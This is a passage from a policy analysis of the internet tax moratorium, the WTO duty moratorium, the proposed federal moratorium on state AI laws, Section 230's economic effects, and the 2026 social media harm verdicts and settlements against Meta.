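Party leaders eventually put the permanent ban into a customs enforcement bill. The House passed it 256 to 148 in December 2015, and the Senate passed it 75 to 20 on February 11, 2016, according to JD Supra (2016). Multichannel News' *Permanent Internet Access Tax Ban Clears Congress* reports that Majority Leader Mitch McConnell had cleared the way by agreeing to consider a sales tax bill. Members were voting on the whole customs bill, so these totals are weak evidence of support for the tax ban. The earlier voice votes are better evidence that few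 House members wanted to be seen opposing it.

### Why it was easier to renew than to end

Official estimates suggested that the ban would cost states little. In *S. 150 Internet Tax Nondiscrimination Act* (2003), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending the exemption for older taxes would cost as many as ten states a total of $80 million to $120 million a year. By 2014, its estimate for a permanent ban had risen to several hundred million dollars, according to a Benton Institute summary. A survey that year found that the seven states still taxing internet access collected $563 million a year from it.

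But these figures covered only taxes that states were already collecting. In *H.R. 3678 Internet Tax Freedom Act Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), the budget office acknowledged that some governments might start taxing internet access if the ban expired. It could not predict how many, so it left them out of its estimate. The ban's official cost to a state that had never taxed internet access was therefore zero, however long the ban lasted.

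The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the ban, assumed the opposite: that every state and locality would apply its sales tax to internet access. It estimated that they would raise up to $6.5 billion a year. That is surely too high, since several exempt states had dropped their taxes voluntarily and California passed its own ban in 1999. The real figure lies somewhere between the two estimates, depending on what states would have done without the federal ban, which nobody knows.

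The politics favored renewal for similar reasons. If the ban ended, subscribers might see a new tax on their monthly bills, and internet providers had an interest in preventing that. Most states had never collected the tax, so renewal didn't reduce their existing revenue. Only the exempt states stood to lose money they were already collecting, and Congress delayed that loss until only a few of them were left. In the 2014 House debate, a supporter of the permanent ban argued that these states had had 16 years to change their tax codes (Congressional Record, 2014).

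State and local governments also weakened their own position. *Internet Access Tax Ban* (Mark, 2007) reported that they told Congress they supported another temporary ban but not a permanent one. Having accepted the policy, they could argue only about how long it should last. Once Congress began renewing the ban in spending bills, a member who wanted it to expire had to vote against funding the government.

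The economic case for the ban had meanwhile grown weaker. A tax exemption does the most good when it brings people online who would otherwise stay offline. By 2013, 24% of adults earning under $30,000 still did not use the internet, but only about 6% of those offline cited the cost of access. Most of the benefit went to people who would have paid for access anyway. The sunset clause gave Congress many chances to reconsider the ban, but Congress used them mainly to adjust its scope or postpone a decision.

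### The same promise among governments

In May 1998, five months before the tax act, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) made a similar commitment, agreeing to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This moratorium also needed regular renewal, normally at ministerial conferences about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains that no member could enforce it through the WTO's dispute system.

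WTO members never agreed on what an electronic transmission was. Suppose someone in Jakarta downloads an American film. The United States thought the moratorium should cover the film itself, while Indonesia thought it covered only the signal that carried the film. Indonesia's reading would leave nearly all of the value open to duty. In 2018, Indonesia created a tariff category for digital goods, though it set the rate at zero.

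At first, members renewed the moratorium routinely. It lapsed in 1999 and 2003 because conferences collapsed over other subjects, and members restored it both times. But as more trade moved online, some developing countries began to see the moratorium as depriving them of potential revenue and of a way to protect young digital companies from foreign competitors. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. Some members had also found they could use the moratorium as a "hostage" in other negotiations, according to WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*.

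The WTO moratorium expired on March 30, 2026, after a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States had wanted to make it permanent, then offered to accept an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey wanted two years. In *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the American trade representative blamed them for blocking a deal, but according to Jose, they also wanted an extension and objected to its length. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. The moratorium was still not in force when the WTO's General Council finished its October meeting, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

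Supporters have since tried to rebuild the ban in smaller groups. Since May 8, a coalition of 23 members has promised not to charge these duties among themselves, and a separate e-commerce agreement with 67 participants contains a permanent ban. In October the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for accepting formal custody of the e-commerce agreement without the full membership's approval, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

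The congressional and WTO moratoriums began in the same year with similar aims, and both had costs that were hard to measure. Voting rules probably explain why their outcomes differed. Renewal at the WTO needed consensus, so any government that disliked the terms could stop it. Governors and mayors have no vote in Congress, and the senators who objected could delay the permanent ban but not defeat it. A temporary policy is therefore not bound to become permanent, but the WTO case hardly shows a sunset clause working as intended, because most members still wanted to keep the moratorium and it ended when they disagreed about how long to extend it.

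Its expiry may not change much for a while. Jose expects few countries to start charging duties soon, because customs officials would have to work out what a download is worth and where it came from.

### The proposal for a "learning period" on AI

In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI regulation. He drew the idea from the 1998 tax act, according to a news report on the R Street Institute's website, *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. A year later, the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate struck it out.

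Critics called that moratorium preemption without protection, since it would have displaced state laws without putting federal ones in their place. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) argues in response that Congress did the same in 1998, when it banned certain state taxes, created no federal tax to replace them, and relied on existing law to deal with any problems. That history is correct, but the legal precedent is a little less secure. Some scholars think *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision on sports betting, casts doubt on laws that simply forbid state legislatures to act, though others read the decision more narrowly.

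The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, rejects the comparison. Alvarez (2025) writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that the tax act was narrow, dealt with a well-defined activity and had a sunset provision.

The sunset provision is the weakest part of her reply, because the AI moratorium also had a time limit and the tax act's limit did not end the ban. Critics of an AI moratorium would do better to cite the act as a warning that a temporary pause can become permanent.

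Her argument about scope is much stronger. People can usually tell whether a state taxes internet access, although the fight over DSL shows that even that question can get complicated. The AI moratorium would have applied to state rules on hiring, health care, housing and elections, under definitions that Alvarez says could cover almost any computational tool. It would also have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws they had already passed, whereas the tax act let states with existing taxes keep them for more than twenty years. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* makes a case for a much narrower moratorium.

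Frazier and Thierer point out that states could still have enforced rules that treated AI like comparable systems without AI. This condition resembles the tax act's ban on discriminatory taxes, and courts have found "comparable" hard to apply even there. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court let Chicago charge a 9% tax on streaming services, although the city taxed jukeboxes differently, reasoning that people mostly stream at home and use jukeboxes in public.

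The exception would probably not have saved a safety rule requiring developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because such a rule has no obvious equivalent outside AI. A general law against deceiving consumers is an easier case, since it applies to both a chatbot and a human salesman.

The analogy works best for compliance costs. A small company that sells nationwide has to follow many sets of rules, whether for taxes or testing, and one national rule would be cheaper. But a mistaken ban would have very different consequences in the two cases. A state that cannot tax internet access can raise the money some other way, but if it cannot require a safety test, its residents have to rely on general law, which often helps them only after someone has been hurt.

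The tax act's effects were also easier to study, because some states went on taxing internet access and researchers could compare them with the rest. In 2004, Congress ordered a study of how the ban affected state revenue and the spread of broadband. Researchers would have far less to compare under a moratorium that suspended nearly every state's AI rules.

An AI moratorium might still be harder to renew than the tax ban, because an accident that a suspended law could have prevented would attract attention that uncollected taxes never did. Until then, the moratorium's harm would be at least as hard to measure as the taxes the budget office left out.

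## Did liability protection cause the American lead in internet services?

Supporters of 1990s internet policy usually credit Section 230 more than the tax ban for American success. According to the R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, the provision has probably produced more economic growth than any other Congress has enacted in recent decades. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) calls it essential for online innovation.

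American companies clearly lead in internet services. They account for 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European companies for less than 4%, according to Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. Section 230's contribution to that lead is much harder to establish, because other factors, including other laws, also favored American companies.

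### Chander's argument

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, makes the fullest case that law was decisive. Chander is a law professor and discloses that Google research awards supported the work. He accepts that universities and venture capital, the usual explanations for Silicon Valley, help explain why it outdid other parts of the United States, but he says they don't explain why so few rivals appeared abroad. He argues that Congress, the courts and the Clinton administration each lowered the legal risk of running an internet business, while European and Asian governments kept it high.

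He asks readers to imagine a venture capital firm in about 2005 considering a start-up less than a year old. The start-up has millions of users, who share text, photos and videos, but it is losing money and needs a large investment to survive. If the company had to check users' posts as a publisher would, or could face claims that it aided copyright infringement on a huge scale, the investment might all go to lawyers and damages. A court might also order the company to monitor its site by hand, at a cost greater than its revenue. American law removed most of this danger, so investors could fund companies through the period when most start-ups fail.

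Section 230 would have addressed only some of these investors' worries, because it does not cover copyright. Chander credits a set of policies, including the 1998 copyright safe harbor and weak privacy law, which he calls "a cobbled industrial policy". Some of his most striking foreign examples also concern copyright. Google and Yahoo, for instance, kept their search servers for Japan outside the country because they feared that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. Chander could be right that law made Silicon Valley even if most of the effect came from laws other than Section 230.

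### What early dismissal is worth to a start-up

Section 230 is supposed to help investment by letting a company end a lawsuit before it becomes expensive. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, interviewed lawyers about what each stage of a lawsuit costs. Its *Section 230 Cost Report* puts a motion to dismiss at $15,000 to $80,000, and a case that continues through discovery, the gathering of evidence before trial, at $100,000 to more than $500,000. Most of the lawyers could only guess at the later costs. In *Testimony of Kate Tummarello* (2024), Engine's director told a House subcommittee that an average start-up at the earliest funding stage has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses.

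One company in Engine's network runs a site where people review how accessible public places are. Suppose a similar start-up spends $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that a restaurant will sue it over a review. Suppose also that a motion to dismiss costs $40,000, that taking a case through discovery costs $300,000, and that the start-up would win either way.

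| | With early dismissal | Without early dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one lawsuit | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Time the same money would run the company | About three weeks | About five and a half months |
| Expected legal cost per year | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of annual budget | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The difference in expected cost is only $26,000 a year, which would not put off many investors. But a start-up that is sued has to pay the whole bill, and one with six months of cash would have almost nothing left even if it won. The chance of a suit would probably rise too, because a restaurant with a weak case could demand a settlement of, say, $50,000, and the start-up would save money by paying. If the chance of a suit rose to 30%, the expected cost would be $90,000 a year, or 14% of the budget.

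This example is a good argument that early dismissal matters to small companies, though Ardia's study showed that real cases are slower and less certain. It also leaves out the cheapest response, which is to delete the review as soon as the restaurant complains. Engine estimates that answering a threatening letter costs up to about $3,000. A rule that protected companies only if they removed posts on request would therefore keep the start-up's legal costs fairly low. It would help the business less, because a site that deletes bad reviews whenever a restaurant objects is of little use to someone in a wheelchair.

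Tummarello described Section 230 as a faster way to reach an "inevitable legal conclusion", since the First Amendment protects most of the posts people complain about. That is true of many honest reviews, but Section 230 also changed the outcome of some cases. Kenneth Zeran, for example, might have won his case against AOL under the older rule for bookstores. If Tummarello is mostly right, however, American websites would have had considerable protection even without the statute, and Section 230 itself contributed less than its supporters suggest.

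### Asking investors and following their money

*The Impact of U.S. Internet Copyright Regulations on Early-Stage Investment*, by Le Merle, Sarma and colleagues at the consulting firm Booz & Company, reports a survey of 189 American angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. Google paid for the study. Under existing copyright law, 27% of the investors were interested in investing in companies that distribute digital content. Only 5% would be interested if websites were liable for whatever their users uploaded. If websites could resolve disputes quickly, 57% would be interested, which fits the argument about early dismissal.

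However, survey respondents risk no money, and some of these answers are hard to take literally. The investors said they would need an extra return of twenty times their investment to accept liability for websites, when angel investments typically return about three times the original stake. The 27% also measures interest under notice and takedown, because that was already the rule for copyright. The survey therefore suggests that investors dislike full liability, but gives no evidence that they need complete immunity.

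Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, studied what investors did after a copyright ruling. Their funders included a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in their homes. Television and film companies sued and won, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in August 2008. The reversal was good news for cloud computing companies, whose customers may also store copyrighted files on company servers. Investors had reason to worry about such lawsuits, because record companies had sued the investors behind Napster, who settled for an estimated nine-figure sum.

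Lerner and Rafert compared the United States with the European Union, where the ruling did not apply. They measured cloud companies' share of venture funding for information technology from 2006 to 2010. After the ruling, that share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more in the United States than in Europe. They estimated that the ruling, together with French and German decisions that reached the opposite conclusion, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

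Several checks support their explanation. They found no similar increase for internet companies in general. The effect was clear for cloud companies that store customers' files but not for those that sell ready-made software, which had less to fear from copyright suits. Funding also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, than in the rest of the country.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. American cloud funding rose from $131 million a quarter to about $185 million, which added roughly $540 million over the ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate of the effect is larger than that, which implies that funding would have fallen without the ruling. It might have, since the financial crisis deepened a few weeks later, but European funding is a poor guide to what would have happened in America. European cloud companies had been receiving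 only $7 million a quarter, so one large deal could have changed the comparison.

The estimates for Europe are weaker still. Lerner and Rafert conclude that a French ruling against an online video recorder reduced cloud investment in France. But their data show no French cloud investment in the three years before the ruling and a small amount afterward, so investment didn't fall but only grew more slowly than elsewhere in Europe.

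Their study is good evidence that investors respond to legal risk. It doesn't measure Section 230, and it doesn't show that more investment was better for society, as they acknowledge. Ellig, an economist who commented on a 2020 proposal to narrow Section 230, similarly noted that extra venture funding counts as a benefit only if there were too few start-ups to begin with.

### Estimates for whole industries

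Industry groups have published much larger estimates. Internet Association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts The U.S. Economy* (2017) publicized a NERA Economic Consulting estimate that weaker protection would reduce U.S. employment by 425,000 jobs and output by $44 billion each year. The association represented large internet companies.

NERA's researchers surveyed consumers about more advertising on search engines and higher prices for cloud storage, and estimated that revenue from the two services would fall by 10%. They then applied the same 10% to the entire internet sector, although search and cloud storage made up only 18% of it. They had no evidence that customers of the other 82% would react the same way. The association also claimed a loss of 4.25 million jobs over ten years, which is the annual figure multiplied by ten and may count the same lost job ten times. The estimate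 covers Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor together, so it cannot show the value of either one alone.

Oxera's *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015), which Google commissioned, used a simulation based partly on interviews with 20 experts. The simulation predicted that clear rules with low compliance costs would raise the success rate of start-ups that host or carry users' content by 4% in Chile and 24% in Thailand, where existing law included prison sentences. Oxera presents these figures only as orders of magnitude. They estimate the value of clear, low-cost rules, which could include a well-designed takedown system.

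*Online Intermediaries* (2012), a Copenhagen Economics study that the European trade group EDiMA paid for, examined the economic contribution of companies that rely on Europe's liability rules. According to Oxera, the study put the contribution of online intermediaries at about €220 billion, or 1.4% of European output. This figure measures the size of the industry, most of which might have existed under different rules. The study is still useful as evidence that European companies credited their success to conditional protection, much as American companies credit theirs to immunity.

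### Growth under conditional protection

The best way to isolate the effect of immunity is to look at companies that had something weaker. American companies themselves had weaker protection for copyright. The safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 works in three steps:

1. A copyright owner sends the service a notice that identifies the material precisely enough to find it.
2. The service removes the material promptly.
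3. The service tells the user, who can send a counter-notice asking for the material back.

A service that follows these steps is not liable for the infringement and does not have to search for infringing material itself. *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2019), which received British public funding, reviews twenty years of research on the system. One database recorded only 734 notices to Google between March 2002 and August 2005. By 2019 Google had received more than four billion individual requests to remove material. Erickson and Kretschmer conclude that the potential for abuse is real but probably overstated, and they warn that researchers know "very little" about how liability rules affect the different parties.

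YouTube became the leading video site under this system, even though hosting users' videos carried an obvious copyright risk. According to Le Merle and colleagues, it spent 50,000 hours and $30 million building software that compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. YouTube's growth shows that a service can become large without complete immunity from copyright claims. But conditional protection can be expensive, and few start-ups could have paid for such software.

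Inserra cites contrary evidence from Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt and a defender of Section 230, who found in 2019 that 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with slightly less than 8% of digital music start-ups, which depend on the copyright safe harbor. But the two businesses differ in more than their liability. Users give a social network its content for free, whereas a music service may have to negotiate licenses with several owners for a single song. Social networks also depend on the copyright safe harbor when their users post songs and films.

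Copyright is also an imperfect guide to libel, because software can often recognize a copied film but cannot tell whether an accusation that a dentist reuses needles is true. A takedown rule for libel would probably lead companies to delete more lawful posts, as Judge Wilkinson predicted in *Zeran*, but no one can estimate how many from YouTube's copyright record.

The European Union applied conditional protection more widely, covering libel as well as copyright. Under its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that hosts users' material is liable only once it knows that the material is there and is illegal. The directive also forbids governments from requiring general monitoring and leaves the complaint procedure to each country.

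This is close to the rule that protected CompuServe in 1991. A European message board did not have to read every post in advance, so it did not face the danger that Prodigy had faced in New York. The main difference from American law was that once someone complained, the European company had to judge the complaint or delete the post. Chander calls European liability rules strict in his summary, but in his introduction he mainly blames copyright and privacy law for Europe's difficulties and associates strict liability for users' posts with Asia.

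American companies also had to follow the directive's rules in Europe, and they still became the leading services there. This is evidence against the view that platforms cannot survive with only conditional protection, but it does not settle the question, because many of these companies had already grown large in the United States, where they had more protection.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

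Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues that strict digital regulation is not the main reason Europe has so few large technology companies. She gives four others:

- Europe's digital market is divided along national lines, so a company that succeeds in one country can't easily expand across the continent.
- Its capital markets are less developed, which limits the money available to growing companies.
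- Its bankruptcy laws are harsher on people whose businesses fail, which discourages them from taking risks.
- It has not used immigration policy to attract foreign talent as effectively as the United States has.

The venture funding data support her second point. Before the Cablevision ruling shifted the law in their favor, American cloud companies were already receiving almost 19 times as much venture capital as European ones. Until then, American courts had mostly ruled against companies that stored or transmitted copyrighted material without permission.

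The American lead also extends to products that have little to do with users' posts. Apple sells devices and Microsoft sells software, and both are among the world's most valuable companies. Bradford notes that the ten largest companies investing in quantum computing are all American or Chinese. If Section 230 were the main cause, the American lead should be concentrated in services that host what other people write. Larry Sonsini, a lawyer who advised Google and Netscape, considers the light regulation of the 1990s necessary to the internet's growth. But he recalls in Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024) that Silicon Valley had already succeeded in semiconductors and personal computers, with little regulation, in the decades before Section 230.

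China also complicates the claim. Its government holds platforms responsible for policing what users post, yet Tencent and Alibaba became very large companies. They had a huge domestic market and protection from several American rivals. Their growth shows that platforms can become large without legal immunity, but it doesn't show that they can do so while letting people speak freely.

Bradford's critics reply that European regulation did drive people and money away. The R Street Institute says uncertainty about the rules sent many of Europe's best innovators and investors to America. It also points out that Ira Magaziner, who helped write the 1997 Framework, was already criticizing Europe's government privacy boards in 1999. European privacy regulation therefore predates the GDPR, Europe's best-known privacy law, which took effect in 2018, too late to explain why Google and Facebook started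 in America. Critics can point to these older rules, but they still need evidence that the rules did more damage than the problems on Bradford's list.

A better reply to Bradford is that capital and liability are connected. Chander describes investors who hesitate because of legal risk, so Europe's shortage of venture capital could be partly a result of its laws. Lerner and Rafert's findings make this plausible. Their estimates of the ruling's effect work out at $73 million to $130 million a quarter, about as large as the earlier gap of $124 million a quarter between American and European cloud funding. But that gap had opened before the ruling, so the ruling cannot explain it. Bradford claims only that regulation is not the primary cause, so liability rules could still be a secondary one.

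### What Section 230 itself added

Large services could hardly have let the public post freely if they had been liable for every message they had not read. Some protection was probably necessary, but the copyright safe harbor and the European directive both provided it. Section 230, as courts have read it since *Zeran*, went further by protecting a company that knows about a harmful post and leaves it up, and by making lawsuits cheaper to end.

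That addition was probably valuable to review sites, consumer complaint boards and small forums, which often host posts that somebody wants removed and lack the money to defend them. It mattered much less to a company selling phones or software. For a search engine or a video site, copyright was at least as serious a threat, and Section 230 did not protect against copyright claims.

None of the studies above compares Section 230 with a notice-based rule for libel, so they don't show how much the immunity contributed. They do give good reason to think that American law as a whole encouraged investment by reducing legal risk. If Congress had adopted the CompuServe rule for moderated services in 1996, the United States would probably still have led the world in internet services, though with fewer sites willing to leave a review up after its subject complained.

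## Did the protection entrench large platforms and delay action on social media harms?

Critics of Section 230 generally accept that it helped American internet companies grow, but they claim that it also let a few platforms dominate the industry, kept courts from learning through lawsuits how those platforms harmed people, and became too hard to amend. The evidence for these three claims differs considerably, and someone can accept one without the others.

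### Large platforms and small rivals

Section 230 protects every website, but it is worth more to a company whose users post more. Without it, a service with a billion users might have had to hire many more moderators or stay smaller. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, says that Congress wanted to give small companies room to innovate and that many of the companies it protected are now worth billions or trillions of dollars. Her statement appears in *Graham Leads Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity, Protect Americans Online* (2025), from Senator Lindsey Graham's office.

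However, the same companies lead in Europe, where they have only conditional protection. Network effects are a more likely explanation for their lead. People join the social network their friends already use, so each new member makes it harder for a rival to attract the next one, whatever the liability rules are.

Acquisitions also helped entrench large platforms. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and American antitrust officials let both deals go through. In 2020 the FTC sued, alleging that Facebook, now called Meta, had kept an illegal monopoly by buying companies it saw as threats. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta still had a monopoly, and found that it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed. The market had changed in the 13 years between the Instagram deal and the ruling, so the ruling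 doesn't show that the acquisitions were harmless when Facebook made them.

The government did win its case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and other companies to make Google their default search engine. Google paid more than $26 billion for such deals in 2021. In 2025 Mehta banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The payments for default placement explain Google's position better than Section 230 does, since every competing search engine had the same protection from liability.

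Supporters of Section 230 argue that it helps competition. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who now works on platform regulation at Stanford, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 that losing it would be "catastrophic for competition", according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. She cited Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube, which won a major lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. That was a copyright case, so Section 230 did not apply, but a libel suit can be ruinous in the same way. One such suit might cost $300,000, an amount Meta took in about every 47 seconds in 2025, when its revenue was $201 billion.

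Keller's argument is strong against full repeal but weaker against a change that applies only to the largest services. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, suggested at the same hearing that if Congress amends the law, it should make the protection conditional on privacy, transparency and interoperability. Interoperability would let people take their data and contacts when they leave a platform, which would directly weaken network effects. Congress could adopt this idea even if Section 230 did little to cause concentration.

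### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at other American colleges, one group after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual spread to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that had not. Anything else making students everywhere more depressed should have affected both groups.

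They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly 22% of the effect of losing a job. That would move a student from the middle of the range to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. The change is small for one person, but it can push many people into depression when a whole generation uses the product. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavorably with their classmates.

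This is better evidence than a finding that depressed teenagers spend more time online, because depression could be the reason they are online. But the study covers college students using an early version of Facebook, before smartphones and endless video feeds, so it can't show what Instagram does to a 13-year-old. The harm it describes would also have been hard to sue over even without Section 230, because a student who posts cheerful photographs has not wronged the classmate who feels worse after seeing them.

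The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, were more cautious. Their 2023 review found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. It also noted benefits, such as contact with friends and access to news. The review is compatible with a small average effect, which would be hard to separate from everything else that was changing in teenagers' lives.

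New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta produced much larger estimates. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the state's First Judicial District Court, reports that major depressive episodes among New Mexico's young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, used the medical literature and a 2023 survey of students to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with any mental health concern.

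Together those figures imply that about half of all children in that age group had a mental health concern, so Ward must have defined the term broadly. He adjusted for other causes recorded in the survey but could not adjust for those it left out. His estimate is therefore less convincing than the college study's, although it covers the right age group and the current products.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance part of the case without relying on those percentages. He agreed that poverty, violence and other conditions also harm young people in New Mexico, and that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's services. But he found that features designed to keep teenagers engaged at all hours would very probably worsen anxiety, depression and lack of sleep. A court can hold a company responsible for contributing substantially to a harm, which is easier to prove than a claim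 that its product explains a national trend.

The evidence on sexual exploitation is more direct, because the danger doesn't have to be inferred from national mental health surveys. In June 2019 Meta tested which accounts Instagram recommended to adults it had identified as "groomers", and 26% of the recommended accounts belonged to teenagers.

### When could anyone have known?

Braghieri and his colleagues used surveys from the 2000s, so in principle someone could have detected the effect on college students more than a decade before they published. Meta had better information about its own products. The documents that New Mexico's First Judicial District Court describes show what its employees were reporting:

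- By 2018 an internal report had described autoplay, endless scrolling and certain notifications as "addictive-like".
- In May 2020 a presentation on teenagers explained that the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight was still developing, which made them vulnerable.
- In October 2020 an employee wrote that a feature suggesting new contacts was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.
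- In August 2022 a presentation reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed behavior associated with problematic use in a given week.

The public learned much of this in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released thousands of documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and securities regulators. States began investigating that year, according to LAist's *California leads coalition suing Meta over alleged harms*, and sued in 2023. The leak came about three years after Meta's early warnings, and the first verdicts took another five years.

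Critics blame Section 230 for part of the earlier delay, because a company that wins on a motion to dismiss never has to hand over its internal documents. In one early case, a Texas family sued MySpace after a man allegedly assaulted their 14-year-old daughter, whom he had met through the site. She had joined at 13 by claiming to be 18, and the family argued that MySpace should have had basic safety measures, such as age checks. In 2008 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 barred the claim. In 2026 Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep improving its methods for estimating users' ages.

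If the MySpace case had gone ahead, other companies would have had a financial reason to take age checks seriously 18 years earlier. But the family might have lost even without Section 230. The trial judge had also found that Texas law did not require MySpace to protect the girl from the man, a finding the appeals court did not have to review because of Section 230.

Section 230 also never protected a company's false statements about its own product. A state that had seen Meta's documents in 2018 could have sued the company for misleading parents. No state had seen them, even though state attorneys general had investigative powers that private plaintiffs lacked. Section 230 probably delayed some discoveries by ending private lawsuits early, but corporate secrecy and slow government investigations contributed too. Their relative effects are hard to measure, particularly because plaintiffs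 gained both Haugen's documents and a favorable ruling on product design, *Lemmon v. Snap*, in the same year.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

New Mexico planned its case against Meta with Section 230 in mind. According to a presentation by the state's Department of Justice, the complaint targeted Meta's own conduct in designing its products and describing them to the public, and deliberately avoided suing the company as a publisher.

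In the first of the case's two trials, a jury considered whether Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them had they known. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 teenage users a month. In March the jury counted 37,500 users and found two violations for each, one for misrepresenting safety and one for unconscionable practices, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The 75,000 violations came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each.

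In the second trial, Biedscheid ruled without a jury that Meta had created a public nuisance, a category courts have traditionally applied to things like polluted water and noisy dance halls. On August 6 he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it to treat young people. He also required warnings, age-estimation tools and regular progress reports. He held that Section 230 did not bar the nuisance claim because the claim concerned Meta's design choices, not its users' posts.

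Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a single plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled before trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

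| Case | Main legal theory | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, jury trial | Unfair and deceptive practices | $375 million in civil penalties | Meta has said it will appeal |
| New Mexico, judge's ruling | Public nuisance | $567 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | Negligence | $3 million, plus $3 million in punitive damages | Meta and YouTube are appealing |
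| Multistate case, Oakland | Consumer protection and children's privacy | Up to about $17 billion over ten years | Settled, with judge's approval |

Meta argues that Section 230 should defeat the Los Angeles verdict because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform itself, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some force, since endless scrolling would not hurt anyone if the feed were empty. But a company can turn off notifications at night without checking any posts, and the Ninth Circuit relied on a similar distinction in *Lemmon*. Meta's argument is stronger when a plaintiff objects to which videos an algorithm chose. The appeals courts could accept it for some features and reject it for others, so the 2026 verdicts do not yet prove that the design theory works. New Mexico's attorney general,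 Raúl Torrez, expects Meta's appeal there to take "months, if not years", according to KANW (2026).

The largest payment came from a settlement. A federal trial of claims by four states began in Oakland on August 18, and eight days later Meta reached an agreement with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. It denied liability, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

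- Two hours of use a day by default, and none between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- No notifications at night or during school hours.
- No public counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- The option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose what they see.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the day the states announced it. Meta must pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) explain in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. That condition gives the states a reason to press Meta's competitors. It also addresses the problem that a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can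 open TikTok.

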